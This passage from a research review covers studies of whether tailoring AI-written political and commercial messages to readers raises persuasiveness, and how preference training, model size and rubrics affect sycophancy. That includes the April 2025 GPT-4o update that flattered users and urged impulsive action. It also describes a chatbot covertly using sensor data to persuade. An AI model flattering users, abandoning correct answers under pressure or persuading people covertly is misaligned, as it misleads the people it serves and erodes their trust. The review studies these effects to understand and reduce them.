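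The P value implies a 95% confidence interval for the average difference that runs from a loss of about 3.6 points to a gain of about 0.9. The experiment therefore makes a large benefit from this kind of tailoring unlikely, but it could easily have missed a small one, such as the 0.43-point gain in the UK conversation experiments.

Using more information about the reader did not make messages significantly more persuasive either. Each extra attribute added an estimated 0.13 points, and no single attribute was more useful than the others. Participants noticed the tailoring to some extent. Those who read a correctly tailored message were 4.3 percentage points more likely to say it would persuade someone somewhat similar to themselves, and 3 points more likely to think an AI had written it.

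Hackenburg and Margetts give three possible explanations. The best case for a policy may be the same for every reader. GPT-4 may be wrong about what particular groups believe. Or it may know a group's average view but write to a stereotype that puts off many of its members. In a University of Oxford statement, *Effectiveness of large language models in political microtargeting assessed in new study*, Hackenburg reduced these to two: tailoring text is not very effective, or GPT-4 could not do it well when used in this way. A better model would help only in the second case, and the experiment cannot show which is correct.

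Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, whose research had found benefits from tailoring, wrote to the journal to warn against treating the result as conclusive. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed. They had tested one model with one set of instructions, and they expected other researchers to find advantages to tailoring.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues got a similar result from a more sensitive design in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025). In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's view. Some people read a generic message, some read a message tailored to information they had given earlier in the survey, and others had one of two kinds of six-turn conversation.

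The generic message, the tailored message and the more direct kind of conversation all had similar effects. The other kind of conversation, which encouraged people to find their own reasons to change position, was often the weakest. Effects across the study were generally between 2.5 and 4 points. The team had predicted that the tailored message would beat the generic one and that both kinds of conversation would beat the tailored message.

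Because the team measured opinions both before and after, they could reliably detect differences between conditions larger than about 1.5 points. Tailoring may still have added a point or less. They also looked for groups that responded especially well to one approach. Some groups were easier to persuade than others, but the differences between approaches within a group were generally not significant, which leaves little to gain from matching the approach to the group.

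The team had another model, GPT-4o, summarise each argument in a sentence, and the summaries overlapped heavily across conditions. This may help to explain the result. The team treats the overlap as a strength because it rules out better arguments in one condition as an explanation. But it also means that GPT-4 made mostly the same case in different words even when it had information about the reader. In the town voting on a water-treatment plant, this would be like telling both pensioners and parents about the cost in different tones. If people differ mainly in which reasons they find convincing, changing the tone will not make a message much more persuasive.

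### Personality and advertising

The evidence in favour of tailoring comes mostly from studies of personality. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. GPT-3 and ChatGPT wrote adverts and climate speeches to suit people with particular traits or moral values, such as one iPhone advert for extraverts and another for introverts. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

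Most of these tests compared a matched message with a mismatched one, so the team acknowledge that the difference could come from matched messages doing better or from mismatched messages doing worse. Only the last study included generic messages. For that study, the team went back to 297 people whose personalities they had already measured, picked out each person's most unusual trait, and had ChatGPT write adverts for that trait. Each person rated a tailored and a generic advert for a weekend in Rome, then did the same for Nike trainers.

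The tailored advert did better for Rome. In a comparison of only the first advert each person saw, it scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale, and people said they would pay $117 more for the trip. Comparing each person's ratings of both adverts gave smaller differences of 0.24 points and $58. For the trainers, neither difference was significant.

Matz and colleagues suggest that a trip leaves more room for tailoring than trainers do, since an advert can offer nightlife to one person and museums to another. The team also described the reader to ChatGPT differently for each product. For Rome they named the trait and whether the person scored high or low on it, but for the trainers they used adjectives such as "disorganized and careless", which may not have produced appealing adverts. Whether a policy is more like the trip or the trainers may depend on how many different reasons there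 are to support it, but the study did not test this because neither product was political.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) tested political adverts in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, focusing on openness to experience, a trait that reflects how much a person likes novelty. In two experiments, British participants rated the persuasiveness of ten real Facebook adverts. In two more, participants rated adverts that GPT-3 or ChatGPT had rewritten to appeal to people high or low in openness. The team then measured how much ratings fell as the gap between the participant's openness and the advert's grew.

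Ratings fell most for the real adverts, with coefficients of −0.07 and −0.08. The coefficient was −0.03 for ChatGPT's adverts and −0.01 for GPT-3's, though the GPT-3 result narrowly missed statistical significance. The effects were small, but the team argue that small effects matter at scale. They calculate that removing the typical mismatch would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. However, the team count anyone who rates an advert above the midpoint of the persuasiveness scale as persuaded, whether or not that person changes their mind.

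This study found that better-matched adverts were more persuasive than worse-matched ones. Noels and colleagues summarise it as showing that matched adverts beat generic ones, but no one rated a generic version of the rewritten adverts, so the experiments don't show this. A follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), found that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of adverts targeted by personality.

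*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared adverts by language models with adverts by human experts. When both wrote for a particular personality, 400 participants preferred the AI's adverts 51.1% of the time, indistinguishable from an even split. When both used general appeals such as authority or scarcity, 800 participants preferred the AI's adverts 59.1% of the time. Neither comparison tested tailored adverts against generic ones.

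The study does not show whether AI is better at generic persuasion than at tailoring, because its two experiments used different people and different kinds of advert, and the second included images. Neither experiment shows whether a tailored advert persuades more than a generic one by the same writer. A model could match human experts at tailoring because both do it well or because tailoring makes neither's adverts more persuasive.

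### Debates with and without personal data

The best-known result in favour of tailoring comes from live debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4. The team randomly assigned each participant a topic and a side. In half the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, which lasted about ten minutes.

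GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with a human opponent who had no such data (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so when one of the two opponents was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 64.4% of the time (1.812 / 2.812). The result does not mean that 81% more people changed their minds.

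This comparison changes two things at once, since the opponent is a model instead of a person and also has personal data. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version with 820 participants, reports the effect of replacing the person with a model alone. GPT-4 without personal data raised the odds by 21.3% compared with a human, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.31). Personal data did not make human opponents significantly more persuasive either.

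The effect of tailoring is the difference between GPT-4 with personal data and GPT-4 without it. The team originally reported this difference as significant (P = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (2026) attributes that result to a calculation error and gives the correct P value as 0.07. Personal data raised the odds by 48.7%, but the confidence interval runs from −2.9% to 127.6%. This means GPT-4 with personal data would beat GPT-4 without it in about 60% of debates (interval 49% to 69%).

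Even after the correction, the estimated benefit of tailoring is fairly large, and the data fit a big benefit better than they fit none. But only about 150 people debated each version of GPT-4. With groups of that size, a simple comparison has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, or 8 points on a 100-point scale where ratings have a standard deviation of 25. Small studies also tend to overestimate the effects they find, because only large estimates reach significance. The experiment is stronger evidence that a model that tailors its arguments can persuade better than an ordinary person in a short debate than it is that tailoring is the reason.

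People often confuse these two claims. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) cites the earlier version as showing that models were about 80% more persuasive when they had their opponent's demographic details. In its own experiment, 33 people each debated GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, four times and read two written arguments. The table shows how often their opinions moved in the intended direction.

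| Format | Opinion moved as intended |
|---|---|
| Debate, plain | 42.7% |
| Debate, tailored | 34.0% |
| Debate, with fabricated statistics | 43.5% |
| Debate, tailored and with fabricated statistics | 51.0% |
| Written argument by a person | 32.1% |
| Written argument by the model | 45.9% |

The main comparison is between the combined debate, at 51%, and the human-written argument, at 32%. The difference includes the effects of conversation, tailoring, false statistics and private planning, in which three copies of the model discussed each reply before one of them wrote it. The planning could account for some or all of the improvement.

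Tailoring on its own did 8.7 percentage points worse than a plain debate, and fabricated statistics on their own made almost no difference. Every figure in the table has a margin of error of about 17 points, so even the order of the formats is uncertain. Timm and colleagues noticed that the tailored debater used much of its space to empathise and restate the other person's opinion, which left less room for facts. If facts are what persuade people, tailoring can make a message less persuasive even when the profile is accurate.

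### The cost of getting the reader wrong

A message tailored to the wrong reader may persuade less than a generic one. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, wrongly tailored messages moved people by 3.12 points and generic ones by 6.20, a significant difference (P = 0.016). This is the clearest evidence in political persuasion of a penalty for wrong tailoring. The penalty was largest on China and NATO, at more than 7 points each, and there was no sign of a penalty on digital privacy.

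In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) looked for the same penalty in charitable giving. They divided Americans into 24 groups by age, sex, politics and religiosity. GPT-4.5 and human writers wrote short social media posts for six cancer charities. Each participant saw six posts side by side, with one generic, one correctly tailored and one wrongly tailored post from each kind of writer. Participants rated the posts, could like or dislike them, and could give the charities some or all of a 10-cent bonus.

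In both experiments, with 658 and 642 participants, people rated GPT-4.5's wrongly tailored posts as less persuasive than its generic ones. In the second, the averages on a seven-point scale were 4.94 for generic posts, 4.93 for correctly tailored posts and 4.55 for wrongly tailored posts. Judging by these ratings, tailoring would not have helped a charity, and would have made its posts less persuasive if its data were wrong. Wrongly tailored posts by GPT-4.5 also got fewer likes. Wrong tailoring did not lower the ratings of human-written posts, perhaps because the human writers tailored less heavily.

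Donations in the second experiment, by contrast, were significantly larger for correctly tailored posts than for generic ones. Correctly tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for wrongly tailored ones. In the first experiment, correctly tailored posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones, but they did raise more than wrongly tailored ones.

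The gain in the second experiment is also weak evidence about AI. The donation figures combine posts by GPT-4.5 with posts by people, and GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments. The human writers changed from students and researchers writing for all kinds of people to members of the public writing for people like themselves. Caffier and colleagues think this closer match between writer and reader probably explains the better result. If so, the gain came at least partly from human tailoring.

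These studies probably overstate how much a typical mistake would weaken a message. Caffier and colleagues sent an older, religious, conservative man a post written for a young, secular, liberal woman. Hackenburg and Margetts likewise gave GPT-4 only incorrect attributes. A campaign that infers people's traits from their posts will more often get most of a profile right and one or two details wrong. The effect then depends on which details are wrong and how heavily the message relies on them.

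A model that makes stronger use of a profile may raise the effect on the right reader but lower it on the wrong one. In the first example, suppose a new model increases *m* from 5.5 to 6.5 but reduces *w* from 2.5 to 0.5. With perfect data, the average effect rises by one point. With 80% accuracy it rises only from 4.9 to 5.3, and with 60% accuracy it falls from 4.3 to 4.1. A campaign with poor data could therefore do better with a model that tailors less.

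### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears when comparisons with mismatched messages are separated from comparisons with generic ones. The studies by Simchon and colleagues and most of those by Matz and colleagues show that matched messages persuade more than mismatched ones. Hackenburg and Margetts also found some evidence of this, at least on NATO, although their generic message persuaded more than both.

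The strength of the generic message also varies. For the Rome trip, Matz and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a short advert. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to act as an expert in political persuasion and to choose its arguments, tone and style for the greatest effect. The second prompt is closer to what a competent propagandist would use, and it leaves less room for tailoring to improve the message.

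Ratings of persuasiveness are another source of disagreement. Simchon and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which these ratings correlated at 0.41 with measures of attitudes or intentions. In the donation study, ratings correlated with money at 0.34 in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. Ratings therefore explain some of the variation in these outcomes, but not most of it. When Matz and colleagues showed each person only one version of an advert or speech, matching raised the ratings but did not significantly change how much people were willing to pay or donate.

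*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured both how persuasive people found a chatbot and how far their attitudes moved in the same conversations. The chatbot argued with 24 people who wore virtual-reality headsets, and in some conversations it secretly received data on their heart rate and pupil size. At first, people rated the version with this data 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale, but the advantage shrank to 0.33 points after the team told them about the sensors. Across all the conversations, attitudes moved 0.57 points further with the data than without it, and the team found no clear evidence that this gap changed once people knew.

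With 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real change in that gap. When the chatbot received the data, it also had extra instructions and asked fewer questions, so the data may not have caused the difference. Still, the experiment shows that a rating can overstate the change in opinion.

It is unclear whether personality is a better basis for tailoring than demographics. The positive results come mainly from studies that tailored to personality and the null results mainly from studies that tailored to demographics, but the two sets of studies also differ in their baselines, outcomes and sample sizes. Personality might work better because it is a better guide to how a person likes to be addressed. But personality is also harder for a campaign to find out. Matz and colleagues used a 30-question test, while a voter file may already list age and party.

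Giving the model more of a person's personality traits could also backfire. When Matz and colleagues used several traits in one advert, ChatGPT wrote a sentence for each trait instead of combining them. None of these studies was a large experiment that tailored political messages to personality, included a strong generic message and measured opinions before and after. Such an experiment would help to settle the question.

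How a campaign chooses its messages may matter more than the kind of data it has. Hackenburg and Margetts describe a 2023 study by Tappin and colleagues as the most extensive evaluation of political microtargeting at the time. Tappin's team first tested messages on real people, then used machine learning to predict which message would work best for whom. This approach clearly outperformed other strategies, but only on some issues. GPT-4 tailored its messages without such test results. Tailoring may therefore help a campaign that can measure responses, even if it doesn't help one that relies on a model's untested predictions.

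### Testing size and tailoring together

None of these experiments can show whether a larger model gains more from tailoring. That would require at least two models that differ only in size, each writing both generic and tailored messages. The table uses invented effects for three models to show why the comparison needs all four combinations.

| Model | Generic | Tailored | Gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
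| Small | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Large, better at arguing | 7.0 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Large, better at arguing and at tailoring | 7.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

Both large models write much more persuasive tailored messages than the small one. With the first large model, tailoring adds no more than it does with the small one, and the whole improvement comes from better arguments. An experiment that tested only tailored messages would show that size matters for both large models, but not whether the improvement came from tailoring or from better arguments.

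Simchon and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3 and ChatGPT comes closest to this test for written messages. ChatGPT tailored its adverts more strongly. Its two versions of each advert differed by an average of 0.51 standard deviations on an automated openness score, compared with 0.07 for GPT-3. Readers' ratings also depended more on matching when ChatGPT wrote the adverts, though the two models' confidence intervals just touch.

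This fits the idea that a more capable model tailors better, but it is weak evidence about size. The two models had different training, and OpenAI has not disclosed how large this version of ChatGPT is. The team also gave ChatGPT an extra instruction and used different adverts for each model. Even without these problems, the comparison would show only that the gap between readers who matched the advert and readers who didn't had grown, because there was no generic version. The UK conversation experiments varied both the model and access to personal data, but their separate estimates also reflect differences in training and tailoring methods.

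The test needs a lot of people because it has to estimate a difference between two differences. The number required in each of the four groups is about

*n* ≈ 32 × *s*² / *d*²,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the ratings and *d* is the extra gain from tailoring with the larger model. This is twice the number per group needed for a simple comparison. If *s* is 25 points, detecting an extra gain of one point takes about 20,000 people per group, or 80,000 in total.

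Measuring opinions before and after the messages would reduce the number of people the test needs. If accounting for starting opinions halved the unexplained spread, 20,000 people would be enough, fewer than the 25,982 who took part in the single-message experiment on model size, which used only generic messages. Adding wrongly tailored messages from both models would require more people, but it would also show whether a mistaken profile reduces the larger model's persuasiveness more than the smaller model's.

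## How training on human preferences affects agreement with the user

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the model which side to argue. A chatbot in ordinary use has no assigned side and may simply agree with users who reveal their views. The usual explanation is that people prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their preferences learns to agree.

### From paired answers to a trained model

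In preference training, a reward model learns from people's choices between paired answers, and the main model then learns to write answers that score highly. The reward model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score, *r*(*x*, *y*). In the most common version, the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring of two answers is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)), where *d* is the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%.

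The main model can usually follow instructions before this training begins, and the training penalizes it for moving away from that starting point. Without the penalty, the model could learn to produce strange text that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

Let π₀(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the starting model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*. Training looks for a new set of probabilities, π, that maximises

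average reward − *β* × (distance between π and π₀).

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. The best possible solution is

π\*(*y*|*x*) ∝ π₀(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*),

where ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Ideal training therefore creates no new answers. It takes the answers the starting model could already give and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

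Suppose a user says something false, and 30% of the starting model's answers agree while 70% correct the user. If agreeing answers all score higher than correcting ones by exactly *β*, training multiplies the weight of agreement by *e*, or about 2.72. The share of answers that agree becomes

(0.3 × 2.72) / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7) ≈ 54%.

With half the penalty and the same scores, it becomes 76%.

Even a slight preference can have this effect if the penalty is small. If *β* is 0.1, a gap of 0.1 raises agreement from 30% to 54%, although people would pick the agreeing answer only 52.5% of the time. The effect also depends on the starting model. If only 1% of its answers agree with the false claim, a gap of *β* raises that share to just 2.7%.

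### The condition for more agreement

In practice, some agreeing answers score well and others badly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens in this more general case. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the most common form of preference training. Their *β* is the inverse of the one used here.) They prove that training makes agreement more likely on a given prompt if and only if

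average of exp(*r*/*β*) over agreeing answers > average of exp(*r*/*β*) over correcting answers,

with both averages taken over the starting model's answers. When the penalty is large, this reduces to a simpler condition, which is that agreeing answers have a higher average reward.

When the penalty is small, a few very high scores can make agreeing answers more common even if they score lower on average. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 5, for an average of 0.5. If agreeing answers start at 30% of all answers and *β* is 10, training reduces their share slightly, to 29%. If *β* is 1, their share rises to 71%, because training strongly favours the few that score 5.

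Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of questions, and corrections did on the rest.

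The team then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, the same kind of selection that made models more persuasive in the UK conversation experiments. Choosing from more answers made the model agree more often where agreement had the higher average reward, and less often where correction did. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce agreement overall, depending on the mix of questions and the reward model. The theorem assumes ideal training, so it shows how preference training can increase sycophancy but not how much of the sycophancy in real models comes from it.

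### The first measurements

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a test in which a user gives a short biography and some opinions, then asks a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or research on language. The questions have no correct answer, and the score is how often the model picks the option that matches the user's view. Agreement increased with model size up to 52 billion parameters. Later papers differ on what the study found about preference training, with some reporting that it had no effect on agreement and others that it increased agreement.

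In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) ran the same test on Google's PaLM models. Agreement rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 62-billion-parameter model, and by another 10.0% from 62 billion to 540 billion. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses, raised agreement by 26.0% for the smallest model. This training used no human preferences, so the result was an early sign that preference training was not the only cause.

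The team also tested agreement with plain falsehoods, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the prompt didn't include a user's opinion, all but the smallest of the instruction-tuned models rejected such sums almost every time. When the user claimed to agree with the sum, models of every size tended to agree too.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, moved from multiple-choice tests to more realistic requests. They found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user said they liked it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged it. When users suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, even when they said they were unsure.

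Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's views was one of the most predictive features, though more truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

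The reward model behind Claude 2 had a similar weakness. It scored a convincing sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the user's mistake usually scored above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the team had picked each sycophantic answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

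Training against this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2's feedback became more biased towards what users liked, and it repeated their mistakes more often. But Claude 2 was already sycophantic when this stage began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier stages probably contributed too. Many later papers repeat the point about human preferences without this qualification.

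### Sycophancy at each stage of training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested the usual explanation on SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. After pretraining, each model went through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate example answers, and then preference training. The team measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, how often it sided with the user's opinion (the test from 2022), and how often its personal advice protected the user's self-image. The table shows the average for the three models.

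| Test | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. Across all nine, sycophancy rose by an average of 0.3 points. The largest effect was on Tülu 3, which sided with the user's opinion 7.2 points more often after preference training. OLMo 3 had a larger increase on the same test, 11.7 points, but this came from a later training stage that rewards answers a program can verify.

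However, preference training may have influenced these models indirectly. Much of their supervised fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training, and a model that imitates agreeable answers may become agreeable itself. Yang and colleagues could not test this because the companies do not publish their training data. The result may also not hold for much larger models, since the largest of the three has only 8 billion parameters.

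The team also found a pattern of internal activity that goes with sycophantic answers and measured how strongly the training data activated it. In the preference data for all three models, the chosen answers activated the pattern more than the rejected ones, so preference training pushed towards sycophancy by this measure. But the supervised fine-tuning data activated it about as strongly in two of the three models, and that data contained 7 to 43 times as many examples.

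*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) argues that the word "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each question, they measured how strongly the model preferred its own answer (the lead) and how far a user's claim moved it towards another answer (the push). The model can switch to the user's answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

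In one set of tests, the prompt included a claim about the answer, such as "I think the answer is B". The claim shifted every pretrained model toward that answer, and more so when it came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. Deference to claims in the prompt therefore begins in pretraining. Post-training mostly preserved the ranking of sources but multiplied the lead of the models' preferred answers over the alternatives by two to twenty. As a result, many post-trained models changed their answers less often, even though the claim shifted them at least as much.

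In the other tests, the user objected after the model answered. When the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers. Every post-trained version abandoned correct answers more often than the pretrained model it came from. The released versions abandoned over half of the answers they were least confident in, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most confident in. The tendency to abandon correct answers was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

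The two studies seem to conflict over pretrained models, which abandoned correct answers most often in the tests by Yang and colleagues and least often in those by Yao and colleagues. The kind of objection probably matters. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and read the model's preference from the probabilities of the answer letters. Yang and colleagues used a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with reasons and citations, and had another model grade the written replies. A pretrained model might keep its answer after a bare "Are you sure?" but change it in response to an argument, or because it loses track of a long exchange. In both studies, though, much of the sycophancy was present before preference training.

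### What people prefer and what judges reward

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) re-examined preference data by comparing preferred and rejected answers in three datasets: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which hired workers chose between answers as if they had made the request themselves; Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from real users; and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. They treat agreement as sycophantic only when the context calls for correction or qualification, not when the user is right.

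In HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was reasonable. In HH-RLHF, the gap was 14.5 points when the user had made a correct factual claim and 3.4 when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. The gap for these invalid claims was more worrying in Chatbot Arena, at 23.4 points.

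Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the overall preference for agreement is too weak to support the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them. But they did not train any models on these datasets. Under the formula for preference training, a weak preference can still change a model's behaviour a lot if the penalty for moving away from the starting model is small.

The researchers did test a different source of pressure. Many developers now have a model judge answers in place of people, using a written rubric that specifies what to reward. The researchers chose 20 values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a rubric for each. The instructions did not mention sycophancy, but the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually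 wrong".

The team then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B for 1,000 steps with rubrics that emphasized either one of these values or its opposite. Copies trained to favor the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for copies trained to favor the opposites, a gap of 2.95 points. The gap was only 0.34 points after ten steps and was still growing when training ended. A copy trained with a neutral rubric agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time, so emphasizing the values added about two points.

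This shows that a well-meant rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but the average probably overstates the usual effect because the team deliberately picked values that would reveal the problem. When they picked 20 values at random, some rubrics increased sycophancy and others reduced it. In the same study, giving models a profile of the user, with no further training, increased sycophancy more, by about 7 points.

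### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Willison (2025), a blogger who covered the withdrawal, counts five major updates to this version of GPT-4o since its launch. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. In its longer account, quoted by Willison, OpenAI said the update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial individually. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings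 of answers. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Suppose, for example, that the existing signal scores correcting the user 1 point higher than agreeing, while the new one scores agreeing 2 points higher. If the new signal has 10% of the weight, correcting still scores 0.7 points higher overall. At 40%, agreeing scores 0.2 points higher, and further training makes the model agree more.

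OpenAI missed the problem in its tests before release. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company asked testers to assess tone and style but did not tell them to watch for sycophancy. Some testers said the model seemed slightly "off", but users in a trial rated it well, and OpenAI released it. Such ratings are a poor check on sycophancy, because people who enjoy being agreed with will rate a sycophantic model highly.

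Thumbs-up ratings also come from the people who wrote the prompts. Shapira and colleagues suspect that such ratings produce more sycophancy than ratings from independent people, because a rater who shares the mistake in the prompt will tend to favour answers that repeat it. The GPT-4o case is consistent with this idea but does not test it, since OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. The case is still good evidence that training changes can make a popular model much more sycophantic within one update, and there is no sign that the model had become larger.

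### Why studies disagree about size

The studies from 2022 and 2023 found that larger models agree with users more. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in five-turn conversations and found that larger models agree less. In debates, the researchers told the model to defend a position while the user kept disagreeing. In the other two tests, the user asked a question based on a stereotype or a false premise, then kept defending that assumption. The table shows how many turns the models lasted on average before giving way.

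| Model | Debate | Stereotype | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.65 | 1.14 | 2.31 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.90 | 1.32 | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.44 | 0.85 | 1.45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.85 | 1.39 | 1.90 |

Larger models held their positions longer in every test, but the gain was large only in debates, where the model had instructions to defend a position and the user never gave a reason for disagreeing. That test measures obedience to instructions as well as resistance to the user. It also resembles the situation of a propagandist's chatbot, which has an assigned position and a target who objects. A larger model may therefore be better at defending the operator's position, even if it would agree with the same person in an ordinary chat. The newest commercial models seem to have little trouble with this, since they almost always argued for their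 assigned side in the American experiments on persuasive conversation.

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile some of these results. They tested 56 open-weight models of 0.3 to 32 billion parameters on facts the models knew, under eight kinds of pressure. A mildly worded opinion from an unsure user changed 17% of answers, while an expert's statement changed 55%. Like Yao and colleagues, they separated how strongly a model initially favored the correct answer from how far the pressure shifted it.

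Larger models resisted pressure better mainly when they had been post-trained. Larger pretrained models favored the truth by a wider margin, but pressure also moved them slightly more, and they changed their answers about as often as smaller ones. Among post-trained models, the margin grew with size 2.7 times as fast as among pretrained models, and pressure had less effect on larger models, so they changed their answers less often. Post-training improved resistance in 17 of 23 pairs of models, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

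This suggests why a larger model could be less likely to agree with a user's factual errors but more likely to agree with the user's political opinions. Suppose a small model scores the true answer 2 units above the false one, and a larger model scores it 6 units above. A push of 3 units toward the user's false answer would change the small model's answer but not the larger one's. On the opinion questions, Wei and colleagues found that models did not particularly favor the user's side unless the prompt indicated the user's view. With little or no gap between the scores, even a small push may decide the answer. Wei and colleagues also suggest that larger models may be better at identifying which option matches the user's view, which would make the push stronger.

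But different definitions don't explain all of the conflict. The false sums had a correct answer that the larger models could give, yet the user's opinion still changed their responses. Yao and colleagues cite a blogger, nostalgebraist, who ran one of the 2022 opinion tests on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy at any size. De Marez and colleagues cite a study in which larger Llama-2 chat models were easier to mislead on multiple-choice questions. When Yao and colleagues extended their own tests to Qwen and Llama models of up to 72 billion parameters, larger pretrained models were hardly any better at keeping to their answers, and a user's claim swayed them about as much as it swayed smaller ones.

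The opinion tests are the closest to political propaganda, but their evidence on model size is the oldest. PaLM predates most current post-training methods, and in 2023 Wei and colleagues noticed little sycophancy in early checks of ChatGPT and Bard. This evidence is far from enough to show that the newest and largest models are the most agreeable about politics.

### Reducing sycophancy

Sycophancy varies enough between models to suggest that it is avoidable. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the rate of inappropriate agreement without a user profile ranged from 0.2% to 48% across 14 models, and some Claude models were near the low end of that range.

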